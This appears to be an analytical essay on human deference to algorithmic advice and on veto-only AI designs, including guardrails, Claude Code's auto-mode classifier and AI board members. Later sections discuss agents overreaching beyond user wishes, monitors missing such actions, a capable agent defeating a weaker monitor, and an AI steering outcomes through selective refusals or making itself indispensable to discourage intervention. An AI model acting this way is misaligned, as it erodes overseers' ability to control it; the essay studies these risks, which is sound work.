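People in these models defer because checking isn't worth the effort. Psychologists have found that people also follow a system despite seeing evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews the research and distinguishes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they act on a bad recommendation. Complex tasks and time pressure increase automation bias, and having to justify a decision to others reduces it.

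Some people instead show algorithm aversion, ignoring a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where someone could in principle find the right answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even a good system is often wrong.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested errors of commission directly. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all with some training in AI, six written cases to diagnose with advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted mistakes in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, while the doctors with sound advice scored about 85 percent. The trial was small and the model is now old. Current models make fewer mistakes, but by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning that gives doctors less cause to look for the ones that remain.

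Disagreeing can also take more work than agreeing. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggestions from an AI system. When participants had to supply a correction for every error they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions, even though the system was no more trustworthy in that version of the task.

Blame can have the same effect. Suppose an official thinks a recommendation is wrong with probability q. Following a wrong recommendation brings blame F, overriding a right one brings blame D, and any override takes extra work w. The official gains by overriding only if

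qF > (1 − q)D + w.

If D is four times F and the extra work is negligible, q has to exceed 80 percent before an official will override the recommendation. An official who is 70 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong will still follow it. This would look like trust in a record of decisions, but teaching the official to judge the system better would change nothing.

To tell the two motives apart, a researcher needs a case in which the consequences of disagreeing changed but the information did not. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found one in Kentucky. Judges there already received a prediction of whether each defendant would commit a crime or miss court if released before trial. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail if the predicted risk was low or moderate. The recommendation added no information about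 the defendant, yet decisions without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about 50 percent.

Albright argues that judges followed the recommendation because the legislature that had designed the policy would share the blame if a released defendant later committed a violent crime. The judges may also have been obeying the law, because the same reform made release without money bail the default for these defendants. Under either explanation, they were not deferring to better information.

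### Risk scores in Spain and profiles in Poland

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to judge whether a woman who reports domestic violence is likely to suffer more of it. An officer enters her answers to a set of questions, and the software produces a score from no risk to extreme risk. The score affects how much protection she gets, from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. Officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater.

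Police in Spain rarely change the risk scores that the VioGén algorithm assigns in gender violence cases. Officials said that police accept the scores about 95 percent of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, gives the same figure and concludes that an algorithm is making the decision. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the figure to a 2014 study. The three accounts may therefore rest on one measurement, which would now be more than a decade old.

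An acceptance rate doesn't show how much people defer unless we know what they would have decided alone. The officers choose how to record a woman's answers, so a score already reflects some of their judgement, and they may agree with most scores for good reasons. Aghion and Tirole suggested measuring real authority by counting overrules, but warned that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to fail. VioGén uses a fixed formula that produces a score whether or not officers are likely to accept it, so the count is somewhat more informative for VioGén than for a human adviser.

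The results of following the scores are concerning. The New York Times found that 55 of 98 women whose killings a judicial review examined had received a score of negligible or low risk. The scores could still be useful, because most victims can come from the low-risk groups if those groups are very large. About 14 percent of women with a low score reported further harm, compared with 8 percent of those with a negligible score, so the software did separate the two groups to some extent. But an officer who keeps a low score also keeps the lighter protection that goes with it. Raising the score commits the police to more work, so the easier choice leaves the woman less safe. In January 2025, the Spanish government announced a major overhaul after questions about VioGén's effectiveness (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

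Poland provides stronger evidence of deference without trust. From 2014 to 2019, its job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that 33 percent of people fell into the third profile, which made them eligible for very little help. In 2015 the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that staff had changed fewer than 1 percent of the profiles.

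Yet an official evaluation found that 44 percent of the staff considered the software useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Some of these critics may have changed profiles, but changes were so rare that most of them must have gone along with software they did not value. HIIG notes that the rules made a profile difficult to change. That difficulty seems to explain their compliance better than trust does, though a study of the system by Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska also found that staff relied too much on its advice, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Human in the loop*.

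The figure of under 1 percent probably understates how often staff influenced the profile. GISWatch reports that many of them treated the computer as the ultimate decision maker, but others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment and sometimes adjusted it to suit the unemployed person. Staff also filled in the interview form, which had 22 preset answers to a question about the main obstacle to returning to work. An employee who knew which answers led to which profile could have picked one to get the profile they wanted, and this would not appear in any record of changed profiles. Poland dropped the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind it.

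### A fault in a child-welfare tool

The best field evidence that staff can resist a wrong score comes from an accident at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, it marked the investigation as "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

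A fault sometimes fed the tool wrong data, so the workers saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions in 11,802 cases. Workers investigated 66 percent of the cases marked mandatory, but only 57 percent of those marked by mistake. They also caught scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest.

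The workers seem to have noticed real signs of trouble. Among investigated cases with scores of 11 to 15, the county went on to provide services to the family in more than half of those where the score was too low, and in 15 percent of the others.

The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45 percent of all cases before and after it arrived, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent among cases that qualified for the mandatory mark. They were also worse at spotting scores that were too high, except near the top of the scale. They still investigated more than half of the cases with a wrong mandatory mark, although some of those families may have needed a visit regardless of the score.

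De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. The workers could open the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. That advantage of experience may fade as new staff replace them. The tool's lack of explanations for its scores may also have helped, since a tidy summary of the data might have discouraged workers from looking at the records. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study includes fewer large errors than its size suggests.

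### Judges and risk scores

American judges depart from recommendations much more often. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that if Kentucky's judges had always followed the 2011 recommendations, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It actually rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge released only 37 percent of these defendants without money bail. The effect Albright measured is real, but it left most decisions unchanged.

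Virginia introduced a risk score to identify people convicted of drug and property crimes who could safely avoid jail or prison or serve less time. The median judge gave a lighter sentence to about 40 percent of those the score recommended for one. The strictest judge did so for about 20 percent and the most lenient for almost 70 percent, so a sentence could depend more on which judge heard the case than on the recommendation.

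The scores still had some influence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just above and below the cutoff, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

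Judges made many of the departures for reasons other than doubt about the prediction. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they got higher scores, but judges often treated youth as a reason for leniency. Even a perfect prediction would not settle that disagreement. Judges also need somewhere to send people. *Risk and Resources*, based on 24 interviews in Virginia, found that the availability of alternative programmes affected how judges used the scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that the scores brought no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

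Fear of blame can make an official follow a warning, and it also helps to explain why judges resisted recommendations of leniency. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, voters may hear about it before the next election, but nobody finds out if the judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. In the inequality above, D is close to zero for a judge who overrides a recommendation to release, so even a small doubt is enough to prompt an override.

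Albright argues that a low score can sometimes make leniency safer for the judge. Stevenson and Doleac found a hint of this with Virginia's separate score for sex offenders. The policy allowed longer sentences for high-risk offenders and offered no reduction for anyone else, yet sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political criticism, but there were few cases.

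Judges also have far more independence than job-centre clerks or police officers. They have long terms and considerable discretion, and they can override recommendations without approval. This probably explains much of why the median judge follows about 40 percent of recommendations while clerks changed almost nothing. But Allegheny's workers, who did need approval, left a third of the mandatory cases uninvestigated, so rank alone doesn't determine how much people defer. Those workers also had their own source of information, which is the basis of real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model.

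### How proxy advice gained weight

A large investment fund may own shares in thousands of companies, each of which asks its shareholders to vote on directors, executive pay and other matters. Proxy advisers are firms that study these proposals and recommend how to vote. Sadowsky (2026), in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, attributes their influence to this workload. Investors did not have to follow the advice, but doing so was "efficient, defensible, and auditable". Following it saves time, but it also protects the fund manager, who can show a regulator or client that the decision came from a recognised adviser.

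An investment fund has even less incentive to check advice than an overloaded manager does. A fund that owns 1 percent of a company pays the whole cost of studying a pay plan but gets only 1 percent of the benefit if the vote improves it. Aghion and Tirole describe the same problem among joint owners, who tend to leave the checking to one another.

Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen (2016) provide the best estimate of how much the advice moves votes. They found that a negative recommendation from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest adviser, cut support for a company's pay plan by about 25 percentage points. ISS looked more closely at executive pay if a company's returns to shareholders fell below a cutoff, so Malenko and Shen compared companies just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were very similar, but the companies below received more negative recommendations.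 The data are from 2010 and 2011, and large investors have since built up their own voting teams, so the effect today may be smaller.

Most pay plans pass by much more than 25 points, so a negative recommendation rarely defeats one. Companies still try to avoid negative recommendations, and some redesign their pay plans in advance to fit the advisers' published policies. An adviser with no vote can change a proposal before anyone votes, much as the blockers in the bargaining models do.

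In January 2026 JPMorgan Chase's asset-management business announced that it would stop using outside proxy advisers and rely on an internal AI system to guide its votes. This gives the bank control over criteria that an outside adviser used to set. But the people who cast the votes still face thousands of company meetings a year, and they have the same reasons to follow an internal system's advice as an outside adviser's. Sadowsky argues that AI moves the judgement earlier, to the choice of data, the weight each factor gets and the rules for overriding the result. If so, the staff who make those choices gain the real authority, and the fund managers may gain very little.

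Companies may also find a mistake harder to correct. Sadowsky, who sits on three boards and writes from the boards' perspective, imagines a system that confuses a board's chair with someone of the same name who was involved in a scandal elsewhere. The company could call an analyst at an outside adviser, but it may not learn of an error in an investor's internal system until after the vote. Companies would benefit in another way if investors built separate systems, because one adviser's mistake would no longer affect so many votes at once. They would lose that benefit if the investors all built their systems on the same few AI models.

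## Should advanced AI be given a veto and nothing more?

Restricting an AI to giving advice does little to limit its influence if people tend to follow that advice. Some researchers have suggested instead that the AI be able to stop actions but not propose them. They have applied this idea to weapons and to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Programmers already use a version of it, and a few company boards have tried something similar.

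### Weapons that refuse to fire

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described an "ethical governor" for armed robots and demonstrated a prototype in simulation. When the robot's control software proposes to fire, the governor turns what the robot perceives into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and checks them against prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies or if no order requires the attack. After a block, the robot continues its mission, and the governor reports which rule prevented the attack so that the robot or its commander can plan again.

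In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral and proposed to attack them. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. An order required the attack and no prohibition ruled it out, so the governor searched for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to bystanders. It selected a bomb and a position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. This went beyond a veto because the governor chose how to carry out the attack.

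Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a narrower veto. People choose the target as they do now, and the weapon aborts the strike if it detects a protected symbol such as a red cross, a protected site or people surrendering. It only has to recognise a short list of things it must not hit, and it reacts only to those the targeting staff did not expect, because the staff have already considered the ones they knew about. Galliott and Scholz think Arkin's governor has to do too much, because it must work out everything that is permissible, including how much harm to civilians a target justifies.

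Enemy soldiers could put up false red crosses to protect themselves. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already illegal, and that checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross would help expose fakes. They accept that image recognition can fail, and want countries to share code and test images so more people can find the faults. A harder problem is that a missile in flight has to come down somewhere, so the designers must choose a failsafe in advance. A bad choice could kill people nobody meant to attack.

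A weapon that blocks only unlawful strikes also leaves open whether a lawful strike is worth making. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), a law review article, emphasises that the law of war permits force against legitimate targets but does not oblige anyone to use it. In Galliott and Scholz's design, the commander who orders the strike makes that decision, while in Arkin's the robot and its standing orders determine it.

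### A predictor that blocks

The best-developed proposal for AI agents comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and other colleagues. Their 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describes a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. One of its uses would be as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them. It blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold, and it can refer doubtful cases to a person.

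The training differs from a chatbot's. Developers would label most of the training text as things people have said, so that "the Earth is flat" becomes "somebody wrote that the Earth is flat". The system would learn to explain why somebody wrote it, and users could then ask whether the Earth really is flat. The training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, which is meant to give the system no incentive to distort its answers.

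Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put the blocking rule in mathematical form. Let p₁ be the estimated probability of some specified harm if an action goes ahead, and p₀ the probability if it does not. The guardrail blocks the action if

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designer chooses. The left side is the change in the log-odds of harm. The table applies the rule to three actions with α set to 1.

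| Chance of harm if blocked | Chance of harm if allowed | Change in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.30 | Block |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Allow |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Allow |

The rule blocks the first action, which raises the chance of harm by 9 in 10,000, but allows the third, which raises it by 1,000 in 10,000. It is stricter about creating a new danger than about worsening an existing one. A threshold of 0.4 would block all three actions, but it would also block more actions that would have done no harm.

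Small risks can also add up. With α at 0.1, an agent could take 50 steps that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.09. If the effects add, the total is 4.5, which raises a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm to almost 1 in 100. To address this, the 2026 paper suggests a risk budget for the whole task as well as a limit on each step.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows the same effect in a simple simulation where a bad action could kill the agent. Over 10,000 episodes, strict thresholds prevented nearly all deaths. With a threshold of 10 percent, deaths were common even when the guardrail used the true probabilities. An agent that takes a 9 percent risk 20 times has an 85 percent chance of coming to harm.

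### One model checking another

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and that people who see so many tend to stop reading them closely. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced an alternative in which a second model decides instead of the user.

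This second model, the classifier, doesn't check actions that only read files or that edit files inside the user's project. For other actions, it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve them. A quick check approves most actions and sends the others to a slower check that reasons before it decides. If the slower check also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. In the version Anthropic first described, the system involved the user again after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, reports that auto mode stopped retrying declined actions on September 22, 2026.

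Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions, on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreaching actions could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

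Anthropic warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Less than five months after the preview, it made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Hightower (2026), who writes about engineering with AI, reports figures that help explain the decision. Users had been approving 97 percent of prompts, and in Anthropic's own study, people caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands while the classifier caught 89 percent.

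If those figures hold in ordinary use, the classifier is far better at blocking actions than the people it replaced. It can still only approve or block, but it now covers many more decisions. Hightower points out that any company with a safety policy of "the developer approves each action" lost that control on the day the default changed.

### Votes and vetoes in the boardroom

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. VITAL analysed biotechnology companies, and the firm presented it as an equal member with a vote. It could not legally be a director, so the firm treated it as an observer. The firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later said that the board had agreed not to invest without VITAL's corroboration. If the board kept to that, VITAL held a real veto, since it could stop an investment but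 not make one. However, this account comes from the firm itself, which gained a great deal of publicity from the announcement.

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, gave an AI system called SKAI a board seat with voting rights in 2025. SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting, according to the fund's chief executive (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*). Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

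On a board of seven, one vote changes the result only if the other six split evenly, but it can then pass a proposal as well as defeat it. SKAI's vote therefore gives it less power to block proposals than VITAL's veto did, but also a share in the power to approve them, which a veto-only role would not include.

Most boards that use AI keep it to advice. Birchall describes a director whose company buys many others and who asks an AI system to argue against every deal. This gives the board some of the benefit of a hostile reviewer without letting the software stop a deal. In the same article, Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ says the law cannot hold a bot personally responsible for a decision, a problem that an advisory role avoids.

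### The case for a veto

Supporters of a veto-only role mainly want people to keep deciding what to do. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI agent with almost any goal has reasons to preserve itself and gain power, because both help it reach the goal. Judging whether an action would cause harm doesn't require such goals, so people could use a very capable system's judgement and still choose what to pursue. Galliott and Scholz make a similar point about weapons. They think a machine that only refuses stays closer to human moral judgement than one that works out for itself what is permissible.

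Supporters of veto-only roles expect an AI's mistakes to do less harm. If a weapon mistakes a warehouse for a hospital and does not fire, the commander loses that strike but may be able to order another. The weapon can attack only those whom a person has already decided to attack. Bengio's guardrail likewise leans towards blocking an action when it is unclear how a safety rule applies, because each plausible reading of the rule under which the action is harmful raises the estimated risk.

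A narrow task is also easier to test. Engineers can show a weapon thousands of scenes with and without a red cross and count its errors, much as Anthropic did with recorded commands. Testing an agent is harder because its choices affect which situations it meets next.

This case is strongest where people make the proposals, as commanders and investment partners do. In Claude Code, another AI model makes them. The user sets the task, but the agent chooses each command, so limiting the classifier to a veto does not leave the initiative with a person.

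### When a refusal does more harm

Suppose a commander orders a strike on a missile launcher that is about to fire at a city, and the weapon aborts because it wrongly detects a red cross. Thousands of people could die because the weapon didn't strike. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that their framework assumes withholding is the cautious choice. When it isn't, they say, the threshold needs separate analysis, and an agent needs a cautious default action. A veto isn't enough to carry out that action, and the same is true for any system without a safe state.

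The best reply is that the blocking rule compares the risk of allowing an action with the risk of refusing it. If the designers count deaths in the city as harm, p₀ is already high and the rule allows the strike. This requires a broad definition of harm and good, fast estimates. Galliott and Scholz's weapon couldn't make the comparison, because it recognises protected things and does not weigh consequences. A weapon that did weigh them would lose much of the simplicity that makes theirs easy to test. A guardrail also can't help if nobody has proposed the action that is needed.

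### Shared blind spots

A blocker adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the proposer. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of several hundred language models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

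In Claude Code, the agent and the classifier are both Anthropic models. The 17 percent miss rate already reflects some mistakes the two share, because Claude had proposed all 52 of the overreaching actions. But Anthropic took those cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample leaves out overreaching actions that neither people nor the classifier would have flagged, so the true miss rate may be higher.

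Supporters can answer that the blocker doesn't have to resemble the agent. A Scientist AI would have a different training objective, although it would learn from much of the same text and might pick up the same false beliefs. Bengio and Rob Wiblin discussed this in an April 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. As Wiblin understood it, Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos because Mythos was more capable than the alternatives. Wiblin thought a less intelligent monitor could be useful if it were built very differently from the model it monitored, because its judgments would be more independent.

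Bengio agreed, but warned that an agent could defeat a monitor much less capable than itself. He thought a capable monitor that might be dishonest was no better, and compared it to a prison guard who can be corrupted. Developers thus have to trade capability against independence. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are increasingly difficult to oversee, which makes a weak but independent blocker less attractive than it was.

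For now, the classifier is a better check than people because it catches far more dangerous commands, even if it shares some of the agent's blind spots. A company with enough staff to review the riskiest actions carefully could use both.

### Steering by refusal

A blocker with aims of its own could use refusals to steer events towards an outcome it prefers. Refusals can make a single action more likely by a factor of at most one divided by the approval rate. If the blocker approves 99.6 percent of actions, as the classifier did in ordinary use, that factor is only about 1.004. But an agent may take 1,000 actions in a long project, and over that many the same approval rate could make one particular sequence up to 55 times more likely.

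An AI that explains its vetoes has more influence than one that only refuses. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes a guardrail that gives a brief reason for each block. The agent then proposes a revised action from the same state, and the task fails if no action passes within a set number of attempts. The paper describes the feedback as a way to "steer subsequent action revision".

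People can override an AI with a veto if they think it is steering them, but a capable system might discourage them from doing so. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) analyses the reverse arrangement, in which people hold a veto over an AI agent. An agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to make people less likely to intervene, even if the goal is their welfare. It could do this without hurting anyone, for example by making itself indispensable, and people's authority would then be "intact in form and idle in force". The same reasoning applies to an AI that holds a veto and is certain of its goal, because a human override would also obstruct that goal. It does not apply to a system that is unsure of its goal or that values correction.

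Bengio proposes building a blocker that has no aims. His 2026 paper proves that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. Training starts from a randomly initialised network, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among such networks at any given level of training error. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share.

The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated misjudgements. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to make 10,000 wrong judgements, all in the dangerous direction. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. C should be small too, because nothing in the training rewards causing harm.

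The proof is short given its assumptions, so the argument depends on C and R, which nobody can yet calculate for a real system. The chatbot example also assumes that misjudgements are independent, which the theorem does not require. That assumption may well fail, since one false belief about mental illness could produce thousands of misjudgements together. Bengio and colleagues have set out requirements for training such a predictor but have not yet built one at full scale. Their approach still addresses steering more directly than a retry limit, which restricts what a blocker with bad aims can do but does not change those aims.

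### Competition from systems that also propose

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that "tool AIs", which only answer questions, would lose out to agents. A person has to act on each of a tool's answers, which is slow and expensive. An agent can also become more capable by choosing its own data, calculations and experiments. A veto-only system has even less scope than a tool, because it does nothing until somebody makes a proposal.

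Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this concern to whole societies in a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment". Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and voters. If AI systems take over more of these roles, people could lose their influence through a long series of individually sensible decisions, without any system seizing power. A bank that lets only its human staff propose loans may lose its customers to a bank that doesn't.

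Bengio, who made the most prominent proposal for an AI veto, sees the veto-only stage as temporary. He told 80,000 Hours that the guardrail is a first step, and that he intends to build an agent from the same predictor because the world is demanding agents. The conversion is easy in principle. A system that can estimate whether an action will cause harm can also estimate whether it will achieve the user's goal, and software that picks actions by those estimates is an agent. Bengio believes that the safety guarantees can carry over if developers train both parts together.

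The best reply to Gwern's argument is that a company can use a blocker alongside agents, so the two don't have to compete. Bengio accepts that building a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing power needed, though he thinks a guardrail could work with less. He expects most companies to adopt a safer design if it lets them stay competitive.

Claude Code supports him on this point. Its users wanted fewer interruptions, the classifier reduced them, and Anthropic made it standard though no law required it. But the feature was popular because it let the agent work for longer with nobody watching. Kulveit and his co-authors worry about sensible steps like this, and a system with only a veto made this one possible.

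## Which designs and laws keep the influence bounded?

An AI that can only veto can still gain influence by refusing selectively, delaying, suggesting what to submit instead, or being so tedious to overrule that people stop trying. Designers can limit all four, but doing so has drawbacks.

| Problem | Design | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blocker refuses on grounds nobody approved | Narrow, published grounds | Long use in markets and machines | Dangers outside the list pass |
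| Refusals turn into instructions | No suggested alternatives | Reasoning only | More failed attempts |
| Selective refusals favour one outcome | A floor on the approval rate | Proof in a simple model | Bad proposals pass when many are bad |
| Delay works as a refusal | A deadline, after which the case passes or goes to a person | Long use in drug regulation | Unchecked cases or more staff |
| Overruling takes more work than agreeing | Equal effort for both | An experiment on a related task | More mistaken overrides |
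| The blocker earns more by refusing | Pay that does not reward refusals | Reasoning only | Less incentive to find real waste |
| Blocker and proposer make the same mistakes | Independence from the proposer | Accident records and comparisons of AI models | Duplicate and sometimes weaker systems |
| A temporary role becomes permanent | An expiry date | Some use, effect unmeasured | Protection may lapse |

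Only the design for equal effort has support from a randomised experiment, and that experiment did not involve lifting blocks.

### Limits on what a refusal can do

Published grounds for a veto work best when they are few and hard to change. The US market-wide trading halt has one ground, a fall of a set size, and exchanges need SEC approval to change it. The hospital in Shanghai also had written rules, but one edit to its rule for a nasal spray led the software to flag thousands more prescriptions, so who can edit the rules matters as much as the rules themselves. The F-16's ground-collision system can act, but it is similarly bounded because it has one trigger and one manoeuvre.

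A learned blocker has no list of grounds for refusal to publish, but its designers can make it choose a ground from a closed list each time it refuses. The stated ground might still not be the real reason. Staff can test for this by resubmitting the case with only the stated fact changed. If the model blocks a payment because of the recipient's address, a copy with a harmless address should pass. If the model blocks the copy too, the address was not the only reason.

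Giving a reason for a veto is different from suggesting a replacement. An alert that a dose is too high for a child leaves the doctor to decide what to do next, while an alert that offers another drug makes part of that decision. Withholding suggestions should keep the decision with the proposer, though this is only an inference. In Fuad Ali's bargaining games, proposers mostly ignored the blocker's requests, so withholding suggestions may make little difference where proposers have their own aims. It probably matters more with busy staff who will paste in any wording that passes. A hospital that wants its doctors to get suggestions can have a pharmacist, rather than the software, make them.

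A floor on the approval rate limits selection. If a blocker must approve at least 80 percent of submissions, it can make an outcome at most 1.25 times as likely as it was among the proposals, even with unlimited resubmission. But a rigid floor is dangerous when proposals suddenly get worse. Under an 80 percent floor, Citigroup's controls could have stopped only 69 of the 349 orders in the mistaken basket. It would be safer to let approvals fall below the floor, but have people take over the decisions and find out why when that happens.

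Deadlines prevent a blocker from refusing by doing nothing. In the United States, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold. The Shanghai hospital used the same idea when it gave its pharmacists 30 seconds to answer. Letting a case pass at the deadline makes sense if someone can reverse a mistake later. A payment to a sanctioned company is hard to recover, so a person should review a suspect payment before it goes through, and the institution needs enough staff to do this. If 50 cases a day reach the deadline and staff can handle 40, the rest will wait in a new queue.

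### Overrides, pay, independence and expiry

There is evidence that hard stops work better than soft ones, and they can be combined with easy overrides if the two apply to different people. A hard stop prevents the proposer from lifting a block alone, while the reviewer with authority to lift it should be able to release a case as easily as uphold the refusal. If releasing a case requires a written reason, refusing it should too.

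Suppose a reviewer gets the same blame for upholding a wrong refusal as for lifting a right one, and lifting a refusal takes extra work that the reviewer minds 40 percent as much as the blame. The reviewer will then lift a refusal only when at least 70 percent sure that it is wrong. Without the extra work, the threshold is 50 percent. The experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues supports the general point that extra work discourages people from overruling an AI, since people accepted more wrong AI suggestions when rejecting one meant writing a correction.

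The way reviewers are paid can undo all of these limits, as in WISeR, where reviewing companies receive a share of the spending they avert. A flat fee for each case removes the reward for refusing, but it also removes a reward for careful work, so the payer needs audits. If a company gains $100 from each wrong refusal and auditors find 5 percent of them, the penalty for each one they find must exceed $2,000 for wrong refusals to lose money on average.

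Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA as an example of independence, because a team with technical, managerial and budgetary independence checks any software that could endanger astronauts. Claude Code's classifier has a little technical independence, because it does not read the agent's explanations, but one company trains and pays for both the classifier and the agent. The best evidence that technical independence works is still the Therac-20, which had the same software error as the Therac-25 but had separate hardware that prevented overdoses.

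Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a register in which every AI agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. This suits agents that act, but an AI that only blocks needs a different rule, because a payment screen that stopped on its expiry date would either let every payment through or hold them all. The AI's authority over a class of cases could expire instead, with people deciding those cases until someone renews that authority.

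Temporary settings need expiry dates too. Citigroup's staff tripled the value of a trigger during the pandemic and left it there for two years. An expiry date would have restored the old value. But renewal can become a formality. The current thresholds for the US market-wide halt began as a pilot in 2012, and the SEC extended the pilot repeatedly before making them permanent.

### How to detect drift

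A blocker's influence can grow or fade while its formal role stays the same, and each measure below can reveal either change.

| Measure | Sign of growing control | Sign of bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Falls, even on proposals that used to pass | Nears 100%, and planted violations pass |
| Override rate | Nears zero while audits still find wrong blocks | Rises, even for correct blocks |
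| Appeals | Fewer people appeal, and most who do win | Nearly every block ends in a successful appeal |
| Review time | Reviewers uphold refusals in seconds | Reviewers release cases in seconds |
| What people propose | Requests grow alike, or some kinds disappear | Requests move to channels the blocker does not cover |

Suppose the approval rate falls from 95 to 60 percent. With unlimited resubmission, the blocker can multiply any outcome's probability by at most one divided by the approval rate, so the limit rises from about 1.05 to 1.67. An outcome that makes up 2 percent of proposals could then make up as much as 3.3 percent of results, instead of 2.1 percent. Over ten decisions at 60 percent approval, the blocker could multiply the probability of a particular sequence of outcomes by up to about 165.

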